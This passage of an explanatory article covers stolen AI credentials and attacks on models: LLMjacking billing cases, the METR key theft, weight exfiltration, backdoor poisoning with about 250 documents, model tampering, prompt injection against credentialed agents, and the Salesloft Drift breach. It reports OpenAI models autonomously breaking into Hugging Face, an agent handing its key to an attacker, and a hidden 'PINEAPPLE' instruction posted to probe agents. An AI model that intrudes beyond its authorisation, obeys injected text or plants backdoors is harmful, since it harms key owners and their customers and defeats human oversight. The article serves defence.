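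In January 2025, Microsoft announced that it was suing members of a group it later called Storm-2139. It accused them of collecting customers' exposed credentials from public sources, using those credentials to enter AI services (including its Azure OpenAI Service) and reselling the access. A court order allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group depended on. In February, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft, some members wrote the group's tools, others adapted and supplied them, and the group's customers used them to make images that the services prohibit, including sexual images of celebrities.

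Pillar Security's later *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes a similar division of labour among attackers who find exposed AI systems, check them and resell the access. Pillar's decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions, which shows how actively attackers were searching but not how many companies suffered losses.

By October 2026, some thieves were using AI agents to search for keys. CJ Moses of Amazon reports that the company's decoy servers received requests from agents running on ARTEX, an open-source tool for testing the security of computer systems. The requests contained the agents' working notes, which Amazon could use to learn about the attackers' campaigns. In the largest campaign, according to Heaton, the attackers used stolen AI keys to pay for the agents' models, and the agents searched for more keys. These attackers could keep searching at almost no cost to themselves.

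The AI agents concentrated on gateways such as LiteLLM. As Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* notes, the evidence comes from decoys and is of little use for judging the effect on real companies.

Heaton adds that the agents treated any key that had been public for more than 30 days as having little value. They may have assumed that the owner had cancelled it or that another thief had already drained it. That assumption is risky for an owner to rely on, because GitGuardian found that many leaked credentials keep working for years.

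### Jet Night and the price of a call

The best evidence of actual charges comes from *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which Google's threat-intelligence group and Mandiant published on 2 November. Mandiant had responded to incidents in finance, retail, technology and transport. In *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, Muncaster (2026) quotes the report as describing charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals that reached $1 million at some organisations before they cut off access. The daily figure is close to Sysdig's 2024 estimate, but it comes from real incidents.

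One reseller, Jet Night, offers "unlimited" use of leading models for about $60 a month. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that Google believes the service runs on stolen keys. Jet Night has admitted on its public channel to having outages, and Heaton reports that Google attributes these to victims noticing the theft and cancelling their keys. A proxy that relied on stolen keys would lose access when they were cancelled, but legitimate services have outages too.

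In one incident, an attacker used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls for the Jet Night service in under eight hours, an average of at least 17 calls a second. Press reports also say that the service passed almost $1 million in model costs to one victim. If that bill covers the same 500,000 calls, each call cost about $2.

The $2 figure is uncertain because the reports don't clearly connect the calls to the bill. Antipov (2026), in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов*, puts both numbers in one headline, but Sugue gives them separately and doesn't say they come from the same incident. Google's summary also makes the connection doubtful, because "exceeding $100,000 in a single day" would greatly understate the worst case if one victim had run up nearly $1 million in eight hours. The bill probably built up over a longer period and covered more calls, which would make the average cost per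 call lower.

The average cost of a request can vary widely between attacks. In July 2026 a small Polish taxi-dispatch company described a 90-minute attack in a post on Google's developer forum, *$13,946 in unauthorized Gemini API charges* (2026). The attacker sent requests about 11 times as fast as in the Jet Night incident, but they cost little more than a cent each. About a third of them failed, so the successful ones cost roughly two cents each if Google charged nothing for the failures. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000 bill despite $7 budget* describes another attack, in which requests cost an average of 30 cents.

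| Victim | Calls | Charges | Average cost of a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish taxi-dispatch company | 1,041,183 in 90 minutes | $13,946 | 1.3 cents |
| Google Cloud customer with a $7 budget | 60,000 | $18,000 | 30 cents |
| Company billed for Jet Night's usage | More than 500,000 in under eight hours | Almost $1 million, perhaps over a longer period | About $2, if both figures cover the same calls |

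The differences are plausible because calls range from a one-line question to a request that includes a large collection of documents, and models differ in price. The number of calls is therefore a poor guide to the damage.

Jet Night's offer would make no sense for a business that paid for its own models. At 30 cents a call, the $60 fee would cover 200 calls, and a seller would need almost 17,000 monthly subscriptions to cover a $1 million bill. A seller using stolen keys pays mainly to obtain the keys and run the proxy.

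Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking, partly because a stolen model key can produce a huge bill within hours, while a cryptocurrency miner uses computing power gradually. Some attackers also try to keep their access. Sugue describes one who created service accounts, used them briefly and deleted them, while watching the victim's billing page to track the attack's cost. Cancelling only the key used in the latest requests won't stop such an attacker, who can create another account. Heaton mentions an attacker who disguised an account as an internal billing tool.

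### The METR theft

In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests what advanced AI models can do, lost control of an API key. According to METR (2026), one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon and had deliberately made the server's control page available on the internet, behind a Google login. The server held an API key for METR's general account, which gave access to publicly available models.

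The researcher had "vibe-coded" the app, meaning that an AI had written most of it from plain-language instructions. A flaw made the login check fail open, so when the check stopped working, the app let everyone in and gave no warning. For several days, anyone who found the page could use it.

METR suspects that the attacker found the server by searching lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested language models or agents. Such lists are easy to obtain because the organisations that issue website security certificates record them in public logs. The attacker then asked one of the agents for its API key, and the agent disclosed it. The attacker also added their own login key to the server so they could return.

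Over three weeks, an attacker used an API key stolen from METR to consume model credits worth about $600,000, or nearly $29,000 a day. *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* (Mascellino, 2026) describes that figure as the credits' commercial value. METR did not lose that sum, because the model's developer had given it the credits for free. The developer bore the cost of the computing power, which was presumably below the retail price.

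An attack of this size lasted three weeks largely because it resembled METR's normal evaluations, which send enormous numbers of requests to models. Staff were also used to strange errors, including rate-limit warnings, because tests of unreleased models often produce false ones. Not every user of METR's internal dashboard could see the data on requests that had hit a limit. The free credits made matters worse because there was no bill to question and METR could not set a spending limit on the key.

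METR realised that the extra usage didn't belong to any evaluation and traced it to the researcher's server. It revoked the researcher's access, shut the server down, replaced every credential on it and told the model's developer. An outside security firm, Calif, checked the findings, and METR concluded that the attacker had taken only the one key. METR has since clarified its rules about putting its credentials on personal machines and now reviews apps before researchers make them public. It has also added spending alerts to keys where it can.

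The theft would have been more serious if the server had held one of METR's sensitive keys, which give access to unreleased models, to models without their usual safeguards, and to the hidden reasoning that some models produce before they answer. The researcher had no access to those keys. Keeping them separate from ordinary keys limited the damage, even though METR's monitoring failed for three weeks.

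### Harm beyond the bill

Providers often give each account a quota, a limit on how much it can use a model in a given period. A thief who uses up the quota can stop the owner's programs from working, as GBHackers (2024) pointed out in its account of Sysdig's first case. At the delivery company, the website would stop drafting replies to complaints, and staff might spend hours looking for a software fault before anyone suspected theft.

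The provider's records also link everything the thief does to the owner's account. Storm-2139's customers, for example, made prohibited images through accounts belonging to other Microsoft customers. The owner may have to persuade the provider that someone else sent the requests, and may lack the evidence. According to Red Sky Alliance, a security-intelligence firm, AWS does not log the details of individual model requests by default. Without those logs, a company could show that someone had used a model from an unfamiliar address, but not what they had asked it to produce.

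Some thieves want models they could not otherwise use. In May 2026, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money, and that they might want access to frontier models (the most advanced ones). The attackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses in METR's public systems, tried stolen passwords and sent deceptive messages to staff. They also probed a database service that METR had exposed by mistake. The service had a bug that could have revealed unpublished evaluation results, including some from sensitive models. An independent researcher reported the bug, and METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it.

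People who buy stolen access can also use it to harm others. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat-intelligence group, told Sugue that protecting these accounts would help shield others from "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks". The agents in the ARTEX campaign, for example, ran on stolen keys. Unit 42 adds that states could use transfer stations to train their own models on the output of more advanced ones at a fraction of the usual cost, but it gives no example of a state that has done so.

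Unexpected model usage can also be a sign of a larger break-in. Sysdig investigated an attack that began with AWS credentials in publicly readable storage. The intruder gained higher privileges, moved through 19 identities in the victim's account, ran models on Bedrock and started GPU machines for training. A company that noticed only the Bedrock charges and cancelled one credential might have left the intruder with several others.

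### Who pays

The key's owner usually has to pay. Unit 42 says that victims can do very little to recover the money, and that a large bill could bankrupt a small business. Under the "shared responsibility" model that cloud providers commonly use, the provider secures its platform and customers secure their accounts and credentials, so a stolen key is normally the customer's responsibility.

A small company in Mexico that normally spent about $180 a month lost $82,000 through a stolen Gemini key, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reports that a Google representative cited the shared-responsibility model and indicated that the charges would probably stand. By early March, Google had not reduced the bill. In another case, Google's trust and safety team had flagged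 a Polish taxi company's project, but the billing review found "no evidence of abuse".

The customer with the $7 budget also had a spending cap of $1,400, but the bill reached $18,000. According to a Reddit source cited by Tom's Hardware, another user said their bill grew from $44,000 to $128,000 even after they paused the API. Tech Newsday's *Google Cloud users report API key abuse leading to massive AI bills* (May 2026) described several customers who said that Google's automated systems had raised their limits, in some cases to $100,000, while thieves were using their keys. These reports come from the customers themselves, but they suggest that a cap offers little protection if the provider can raise it without asking.

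Providers can reasonably argue that customers are responsible for their own keys and that a sudden rise in usage isn't always theft. A company whose new product became popular overnight would be angry if its provider cut it off. Even METR's staff mistook a thief's requests for their colleagues' work. But the argument is weaker when usage rises more than 450-fold in two days at a business that normally spends $180 a month. The provider can see that increase as it happens, and asking the customer to confirm it would cost far less than the bill. The argument is weaker still when the provider raises a limit the customer had set.

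## What access to data, weights and model files lets a thief do

Cancelling a stolen model key stops the thief from running up charges, but cancelling a credential does much less once a thief has used it to reach the files behind a model. The thief still has copies of the delivery company's complaints, and a model the thief has altered keeps giving altered answers until somebody replaces it.

Security engineers sort such harm into three types. A thief breaks confidentiality by reading private material, integrity by changing data or a model without permission, and availability by stopping the owner from using them. The table applies these types to the delivery company. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during or after training.

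| Permission | What a thief could do | Property lost | How the company might notice | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read training data | Copy customers' complaints | Confidentiality | Access logs show an unfamiliar address or a huge download | Real intrusion at Hugging Face |
| Read weights | Run the model privately, without limits or monitoring | Confidentiality | A large outgoing transfer, or a hidden mark in a copy found later | Real leaks from Meta and Mistral, by other routes as far as anyone knows |
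| Write training data | Teach the next model a hidden behaviour | Integrity | The files differ from a saved version | Researchers' experiments |
| Write checkpoints or registry entries | Swap the model, hide code in it or delete it | Integrity, availability | Hashes no longer match those recorded after training | Microsoft's token allowed it, with no reported tampering |
| Update a live endpoint | Replace or remove the model that the website uses | Integrity, availability | An unplanned deployment, odd predictions or errors | Researchers' tests |
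| Read stored prompts and agent memories | Read what customers and staff have typed | Confidentiality | Access logs, if the company keeps them | Researchers' tests |

### Reading training data and stored conversations

Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, according to *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). They used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in Hugging Face's data-processing software and run code on one of its machines. They then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face found that they had accessed a limited set of internal datasets, but found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or apps.

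Hugging Face saw no database writes from the machines it examined, but Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that this doesn't prove the intruders lacked permission to write.

Stored conversations can be more revealing than training data, because people type freely and the text may never have been cleaned. An employee might paste a contract or a password into a prompt. XM Cyber researchers gained this kind of access through Google's default agent identity, but reported no cases of criminals doing so. Reading files doesn't change them, so a company that keeps no access logs will probably never find out.

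### Copying a model's weights

Weights are expensive to produce, and a thief who has them needs little more than computing power to run the model without the developer's restrictions. The American research organisation RAND (2024) reported at least one and possibly two irreversible leaks of then-leading models, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Neither leak is known to have involved a stolen machine credential.

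The time it takes to copy a model is its size divided by the connection speed. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume a model with 1.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), each stored in 16 bits. That is 28.8 trillion bits, or 3.6 terabytes, which would take eight hours to copy over a connection that carries one billion bits a second. The delivery company's model would be far smaller. If it had 8 billion parameters, copying it over the same connection would take about two minutes, and the copy would finish before anyone could react to an alert.

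These times assume that the thief can use the whole connection. That may be realistic with a stolen credential for a storage bucket, since the files go straight from the cloud provider to the thief without crossing the company's own network.

An intruder on a well-guarded server would have to extract the weights more slowly. Brown and colleagues modelled an attacker who had to hide the weights inside the model's ordinary answers, and estimated that compression could cut the extraction time from months to days. A thief can compress a model much more heavily than a company that has to run the result, because the thief can repair the damage later by retraining. In one test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters lost only 1.6 percentage points on a standard knowledge test after roughly 16-fold compression and retraining. The researchers ran these tests only on small models, so their estimate for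 a very large one is an extrapolation.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) lists two advantages for the defender, the large size of the weight files and the predictable work of a server that only runs a model. It adds that users expect to make an enormous number of calls, which helps an attacker hide. Brown and colleagues favour limits on how fast a server can send data. They also tested a watermark, a hidden code in the weights that records which server held a copy and when. It survived further training, but they didn't test it against someone trying to remove it.

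A thief can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights, by training another model on its answers. This technique, called distillation, requires only permission to query the model. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six China-based AI firms of distilling American models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Brown and colleagues note that a distilled model typically performs much worse than the original, so thieves still have a reason to steal the weights.

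### RAND's security levels and what followed

RAND's report described five security levels (SLs) for protecting model weights, based on interviews with about 30 experts. Each level is defined by the attackers it should stop and includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Control and log access to the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Keep weights on servers only and monitor every copy |
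| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Allow access only through software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Limit in hardware how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Keep weights on a completely isolated network, except in production |

A thief with a stolen service account resembles an insider, since the account already has permission to access the system. RAND's security level 2 (SL2) doesn't cover insiders, so SL3 is more relevant to a company worried about such theft. At the delivery company, the release program could be allowed to tell the endpoint which model to load but not to download the model file.

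Some of the experts thought limits on how fast data can leave were extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) side with the supporters in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Their draft standard puts the weights in isolated enclaves and uses hardware to cap the rate of outgoing data, so that copying a model would take too long even if nobody noticed. They acknowledge that this works only if the model is much larger than the output it has to send. A cap would therefore do little to protect a small model like the delivery company's.

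RAND considered Security Level 5 (SL5) unachievable in 2024. By August 2025, IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* was proposing a national effort to reach it, and Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to have the option by 2028 or 2029. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that companies could already build SL5 centres for running trained models, using proven technology such as data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. But these centres would have fixed software and limited connections, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

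Protecting the file is only part of the task. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extended the framework to the techniques behind a model, some of which a person could give away in a short conversation.

### Poisoning the training data

Poisoning means adding or changing training data so that a model learns something its owner didn't intend. The attacker often wants a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger, so the model passes them.

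Earlier research assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. If so, large models would be safer, because an attacker would need an impractical amount of poisoned text. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this idea in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

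The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model that had learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

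The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. At 0.1%, the share in an earlier experiment, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of that length. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution from the extra clean text.

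The pattern also held in fine-tuning, which is closer to what the delivery company would do. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

A thief may therefore need write access only briefly, since a program could upload the 250 documents, a few megabytes in total, in seconds. Cancelling the credential afterwards wouldn't remove them, and the next training job would read them, perhaps months later. A thief who had to add 155,000 documents would be much easier to notice.

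The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents are enough for any backdoor. In pretraining, the team tested only gibberish output, which is a simple behaviour, and a switch from English to German. A backdoor more useful to a criminal, such as one that marks a certain sender's complaints as never urgent, might need more or fewer examples. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, but Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The largest model they tested, at 13 billion parameters, is small by the standards of today's leading models.

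Checking the data before training may not catch such content, because Thiergart and colleagues describe reliable detection of it as an unsolved research problem. Their standard requires outside data to stay in a separate area until software and people have reviewed it. A thief who can write directly to the approved dataset would bypass that review. The company would then have to compare the dataset with a saved version that the stolen identity couldn't change.

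### A download link that could overwrite models

Tampering with a finished model is faster than poisoning training data, because the thief doesn't have to wait for anyone to train a model on that data. Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally made it possible for the public to tamper with finished models in July 2020, when they posted a link on GitHub to some image-recognition models.

The link led to an Azure storage account and contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, which specifies which files its holder can reach, what the holder can do with them and when access ends. Visitors only needed to read a few model files, but according to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the token let them read, overwrite and delete everything in the account. The account also held private files, including backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret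 keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

Wiz found the write access especially interesting because people were downloading models from the account. Because the models were in a pickle-based format, an attacker could have replaced them with versions that ran malicious code on the computers of researchers who trusted Microsoft's page. Neither Wiz nor Microsoft reported that anyone had done this. Microsoft (2023) said that the token had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk, but did not discuss the danger to people who downloaded the models.

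The mistake lasted almost three years. The token was due to expire on 5 October 2021, but on 6 October its expiry date was extended to 6 October 2051. Microsoft's scanner found the link, but the company wrongly marked the finding as a false alarm. Microsoft cancelled the token in June 2023, two days after Wiz reported it.

An administrator would have struggled to discover the problem, because Azure keeps no record when someone creates this type of token and the storage account still looks private. To see who uses such tokens, the owner has to turn on logging for each account and pay extra for it. If the models had been signed, users could have detected a swapped file, unless the signing key was among the secrets in the same account.

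### Changing a model that is already running

The delivery company's release program has permission to deploy models to the endpoint, so a thief who took over its identity could deploy a model that labels every complaint as routine. The thief could also supply the container that serves the model, as Unit 42 did in its test on Google's platform, and use it to read each new complaint as it arrived.

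Removing the model would stop the predictions, and staff would soon see the errors, but a small change in which complaints count as urgent might go unnoticed for weeks. The company's best chance of catching such a change is to compare the deployment log with its own list of planned releases.

Someone who can run code on the serving machine may be able to tamper with a model without deploying anything. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) used a malicious Python module to rewrite a model's weights in the graphics processor's memory, which corrupted the model's answers. Such an attack leaves the stored file unchanged, so checking the file's hash would not detect it. Both researchers work for Stealthium, which sells a tool for detecting such tampering, and they carried out the attack in their own laboratory. Reloading the model from the original file should undo the change, but only until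 the module runs again.

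## AI agents that hold credentials

If a model reads text from outsiders, an attacker may be able to change what it does with a sentence in that text, without altering its weights. The damage can be much greater when the program around the model holds credentials.

Suppose the delivery company replaces its complaint classifier with an agent that reads each complaint, looks up the order, updates the ticket and can issue a small refund. The agent needs access to several systems, and it may handle thousands of customers under one login. The company's older programs had credentials too, but an engineer decided in advance how those programs would use them. The import program, for example, copies complaints every night regardless of their content, whereas the agent chooses its next step after reading them.

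### How hostile text misuses a valid login

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its owner's. An attacker can type the text into a chat, or hide it in an email or web page that an agent will read later (indirect injection). The model receives its owner's instructions and the outside text together, and nobody has found a reliable way to make it follow only the owner's instructions. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of ten defences that found none robust.

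At the delivery company, a customer might end a complaint with an instruction to look up the last fifty orders and include the addresses in the reply. If the agent complies, it logs in to the order system with its own valid credential. Its role allows it to read orders, so the system grants the request, and the log entries look like the agent's usual work. The agent has become a confused deputy, using its own access to send fifty strangers' addresses to a customer who has no account on the order system.

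Otsuka and colleagues point out that a service can confirm that a token is valid and carries the right permissions, but can't detect whether an attacker's text prompted the request. Stricter login checks therefore don't solve the problem. They add that an agent that has logged in to an MCP server can normally use every tool on it, with no separate check for each one. A tool call also carries no reference to the consent that justified it, so investigators may struggle to find out what triggered it.

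Someone has already tried to find out which agents obey hidden instructions by posting on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. The post contained a hidden instruction for any agent reading it to reply with "PINEAPPLE" and its username (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, *Agents in the Wild*, 2026).

### Acting under its own account or for a user

The damage from an injected instruction depends largely on whose access the agent is using. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* gives the example of a server that connects AI tools to a company's mail and calendars. When an employee asks an assistant to summarise unread mail, the request must run as that employee so that it reaches only their mailbox. A nightly program that compiles a team's calendar has no user to act for, so it runs under a service account.

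If a delivery company's agent runs under its own account, it can probably read every order. If it acts for the signed-in customer, with a token that grants access only to that customer's orders, a request for fifty orders returns nothing about anyone else. This works well against a hostile user but offers less protection when the hostile text comes from a third party, because an assistant that reads a malicious email on a manager's behalf can do whatever the manager has allowed it to do.

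An agent acting for a user sometimes has to use a service account, for instance because the ticketing system accepts only one shared key. Anyone who could reach the tool would then have all the key's access. The gateway in the paper therefore checks whether the user may use that service account before it attaches the credential, and it logs both identities.

Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US standards agency NIST, warns that people also share their own passwords with agents, or run agents on a laptop under their own user account. The records then attribute the agent's actions to the person, who may not have known about them.

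### What a delegated token records

A user can give an agent limited access without sharing a password, usually through OAuth, a standard for delegating access. For example, a support clerk at the delivery company could use OAuth to let an assistant read tickets.

The assistant sends the clerk's browser to the company's login service. The clerk logs in and approves the request, and the service returns a one-time code to the assistant, which exchanges it for an access token. A safeguard called PKCE requires the assistant to prove that it started the login, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it.

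The access token names the clerk as its subject and specifies what it permits, which program should accept it (its audience) and when it expires. The login service signs the token and may also issue a refresh token, which the assistant can use to get new access tokens after the clerk has gone home.

A service that receives this token can tell that the request has the clerk's authority, but the subject field doesn't show whether the clerk or an agent made it. Under another standard, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, the assistant presents the first token to the login service and asks for one addressed to the gateway. The new token can keep the clerk as its subject and name the assistant in an "actor" field.

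| Field | First token | Token after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The clerk | The clerk |
| Actor | None | The assistant |
| Audience | The assistant | The gateway |

The login service should check that the first token is addressed to the assistant, which is the program that received it. According to the gateway paper, the most common mistake is to make the service check that the token is addressed to the gateway instead.

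The second token makes the log more useful and lets the gateway enforce the rule that an agent never has more rights than its user. But it doesn't prevent prompt injection. If hostile text in a ticket misleads the assistant, the resulting request still carries the same two genuine names.

Delegation gets harder when one agent passes work to another. The gateway paper describes adding each new actor to the token at handover, which leaves a complete trail. But Otsuka and colleagues argue that no production-ready standard lets every service in a chain of handovers verify that chain. Services also lack a common vocabulary for permissions, so they can't automatically check that each agent passed on no more access than it had. Both accounts can be right, because the gateway's owner controls the login service and the servers behind the gateway, while agents from different companies have no such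 common authority.

### Keeping keys out of the model's context

Kenney and colleagues focus on the credential itself and divide its exposure into five stages: introduction, propagation, trigger, execution and persistence. At the delivery company, an engineer might paste the ticketing key into a chat to get the agent working. The software then copies the conversation into its history, its logs and perhaps the agent's long-term memory. Weeks later, an injected instruction or an ordinary error leads the agent to reveal or misuse the key. The key's permissions determine what can be done with it, and if it never expires, a thief can keep using it from another computer.

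Some evidence from Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, suggests that agents post credentials in public. Zhang and colleagues scanned nine days of posts and comments from the platform, which had 27,269 agents, and found 572 matches for API-key patterns from 101 agents. At least one match had the format of an Anthropic key.

However, the study does not report testing whether any of the matching strings were working keys. Most of the possible keys that Demir and colleagues found on websites turned out not to be live. More than half of Moltbook's comments were exact copies of other comments, so a single string could account for several matches. The figure is a reason to look for leaks on such platforms, but it is a poor estimate of how many keys agents have given away.

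#### The vault

Kenney and colleagues propose never giving the agent the key. They work for Corvic AI, which makes the vault they tested. The vault stores each credential and the address of its service in a "connector". Code run by the agent receives only the connector's name. When that code sends a request to the approved address, software outside the agent's reach attaches the credential.

The team tested the vault on 27 September 2026 in two experiments, each with one connector. In the GitHub experiment, the agent's code contained no credential, yet GitHub accepted its request as coming from a logged-in user. To check whether the credential had leaked, the researchers searched 20 environment variables and 12 files where programs often keep credentials. They also sent requests to three "echo" services, which return whatever they receive, and found no credential in the replies. Calls to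 OpenAI failed for lack of a key even while the GitHub connector was active, and attempts to reach the AWS and Google metadata services timed out.

All 16 evaluated tests had the expected security outcome. The other connector, for the economic data service FRED, failed because the vault put the key in the wrong part of the request. The researchers report this failure, but their tally lists only one test of whether a connector works, which passed, so it seems to leave the failure out. They searched for credentials partly by format, which can miss unfamiliar types, and they didn't test what happens when an approved service redirects a request elsewhere.

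The results are still good evidence that this design prevents some common leaks. An agent can't reveal a key it never receives, whereas METR's agent had a key and revealed it when an attacker asked. Under this design, the attacker could still have sent requests through the agent, but only while they had access to it.

#### What the vault cannot stop

A vault attaches the credential to a request without checking whether the request is harmful. If the ticketing connector allows deletion, an injected instruction can therefore make the agent delete every open complaint.

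Kenney and colleagues acknowledge this in their risk scores, which run up to 25. They lowered the score for a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but the score for indirect prompt injection only from 25 to 12. The score for a connector with too many permissions fell from 20 to 15. The researchers based these scores on judgement. They didn't run an established prompt-injection benchmark against the vault, and they call that the most valuable next test.

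For the remaining risk, they recommend that ordinary code outside the model check each request, and that a person approve actions such as payments, deletions and bulk exports. NIST warns that people who receive too many approval requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that asking for consent on the user's phone can keep up with agents. Approval therefore seems best suited to a few actions that are rare and hard to undo. The delivery company might ask a manager to approve a $500 refund, but not every $5 refund, because the manager would soon stop checking them.

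### The Salesloft Drift theft

Credentials kept away from the model must be stored somewhere else, and a thief who reaches that store may get many at once. In August 2025, attackers stole OAuth tokens held by Salesloft, the company that makes Drift, an AI chat agent for company websites. The tokens connected Drift to customers' other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records.

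According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attacker had access to the company's GitHub account from March to June 2025 and downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows. The attacker also used GitHub access tokens to look for secrets and took some stored in environment variables, according to a later summary of Mandiant's investigation. The attacker then entered Drift's AWS environment and obtained customers' OAuth tokens.

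Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August. The attacker then searched the data for passwords, AWS keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Google saw no sign of a flaw in Salesforce's core platform, which had accepted genuine tokens. *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

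The internet-services company Cloudflare (2025) was one of them. The attacker first entered its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days studying it. On 17 August they copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Customers had pasted credentials into some of those cases, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious use of any. Salesloft and Salesforce had revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, but Cloudflare learned of the breach only on 23 August.

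Google at first described a problem limited to the Salesforce connection. On 28 August it confirmed that the attacker had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains why one intrusion affected so many companies. Customers saw Drift as an approved app inside Salesforce, but Salesloft held the tokens for the connection. The security of each customer's records therefore depended on Salesloft's AWS environment, which customers didn't control and had probably never considered.

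The clean-up depended on the type of credential. Salesloft could invalidate all the affected OAuth tokens centrally by replacing its own client keys, but customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to cancel each key themselves.

The attacker stole the tokens from the systems around Drift's language model, and none of these accounts suggests that anyone tricked the model itself. The attacker could have done the same to an ordinary scheduling tool with the same connections. In September 2025, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into its GitHub account. Mandiant's later summary identifies the kind of token used there but does not explain how the attacker obtained it.

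### Workload identities, agent identities and gateways

Engineers disagree about whether agents need a new kind of identity. The conservative approach is to give an agent a workload identity, like any other running program. Under SPIFFE, an existing standard, software on each machine checks facts about a program, such as its container image and Kubernetes service account, before giving it a short-lived credential. Otsuka and colleagues rate this approach as ready for production and report that the payments company Block already combines it with OAuth. NIST similarly argues that agents mostly revive old problems such as shared passwords and permanent keys.

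A workload identity shows which container is running, but two agents in identical containers may have different instructions, tools and owners. The best argument for giving each agent its own identity is that a service can then tell them apart, hold a named owner responsible and shut down one agent without affecting the rest. Google's newer agent identities already do part of this within its own cloud. One research proposal also ties the identity to a hash of the model's parameters, so a modified model would lose its identity. That would help against a thief who swaps the model, but not against prompt injection, which leaves the parameters unchanged.

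Otsuka and colleagues argue that identity for agents has to be designed from first principles. Their case is strong for chains of agents that cross company boundaries, which existing standards don't handle. It is weaker when they criticize current credentials for not predicting an agent's next action. Passports don't predict what people will do either, and nobody has proposed an agent identity that would make such predictions possible.

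A gateway puts one checkpoint in front of all the tools. The gateway paper describes a gateway that already serves dozens of MCP servers in a large company. When an employee leaves, administrators can cut off their access in one place. During a security review, a single query of the log showed what every agent had done for every user in the past month. The gateway also keeps the user's OAuth token and gives the AI tool only a session identifier. For a company with many tools and different login methods, this is probably the quickest way to get consistent control.

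However, a gateway that stores tokens for the whole workforce is as attractive a target as Drift was. The paper reports experience from one deployment and doesn't measure how well the gateway withstands attack. The gateway also lets programs running without a user log in with a service account's password, a method that MCP's OAuth rules have prohibited since January 2026, according to Otsuka and colleagues.

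The three approaches can work together. The delivery company could give its agent a workload identity and have it act for each customer through a delegated token. Because the agent has only a few tools to connect, the company could wait to add a gateway until that number grew.

### The state of the standards

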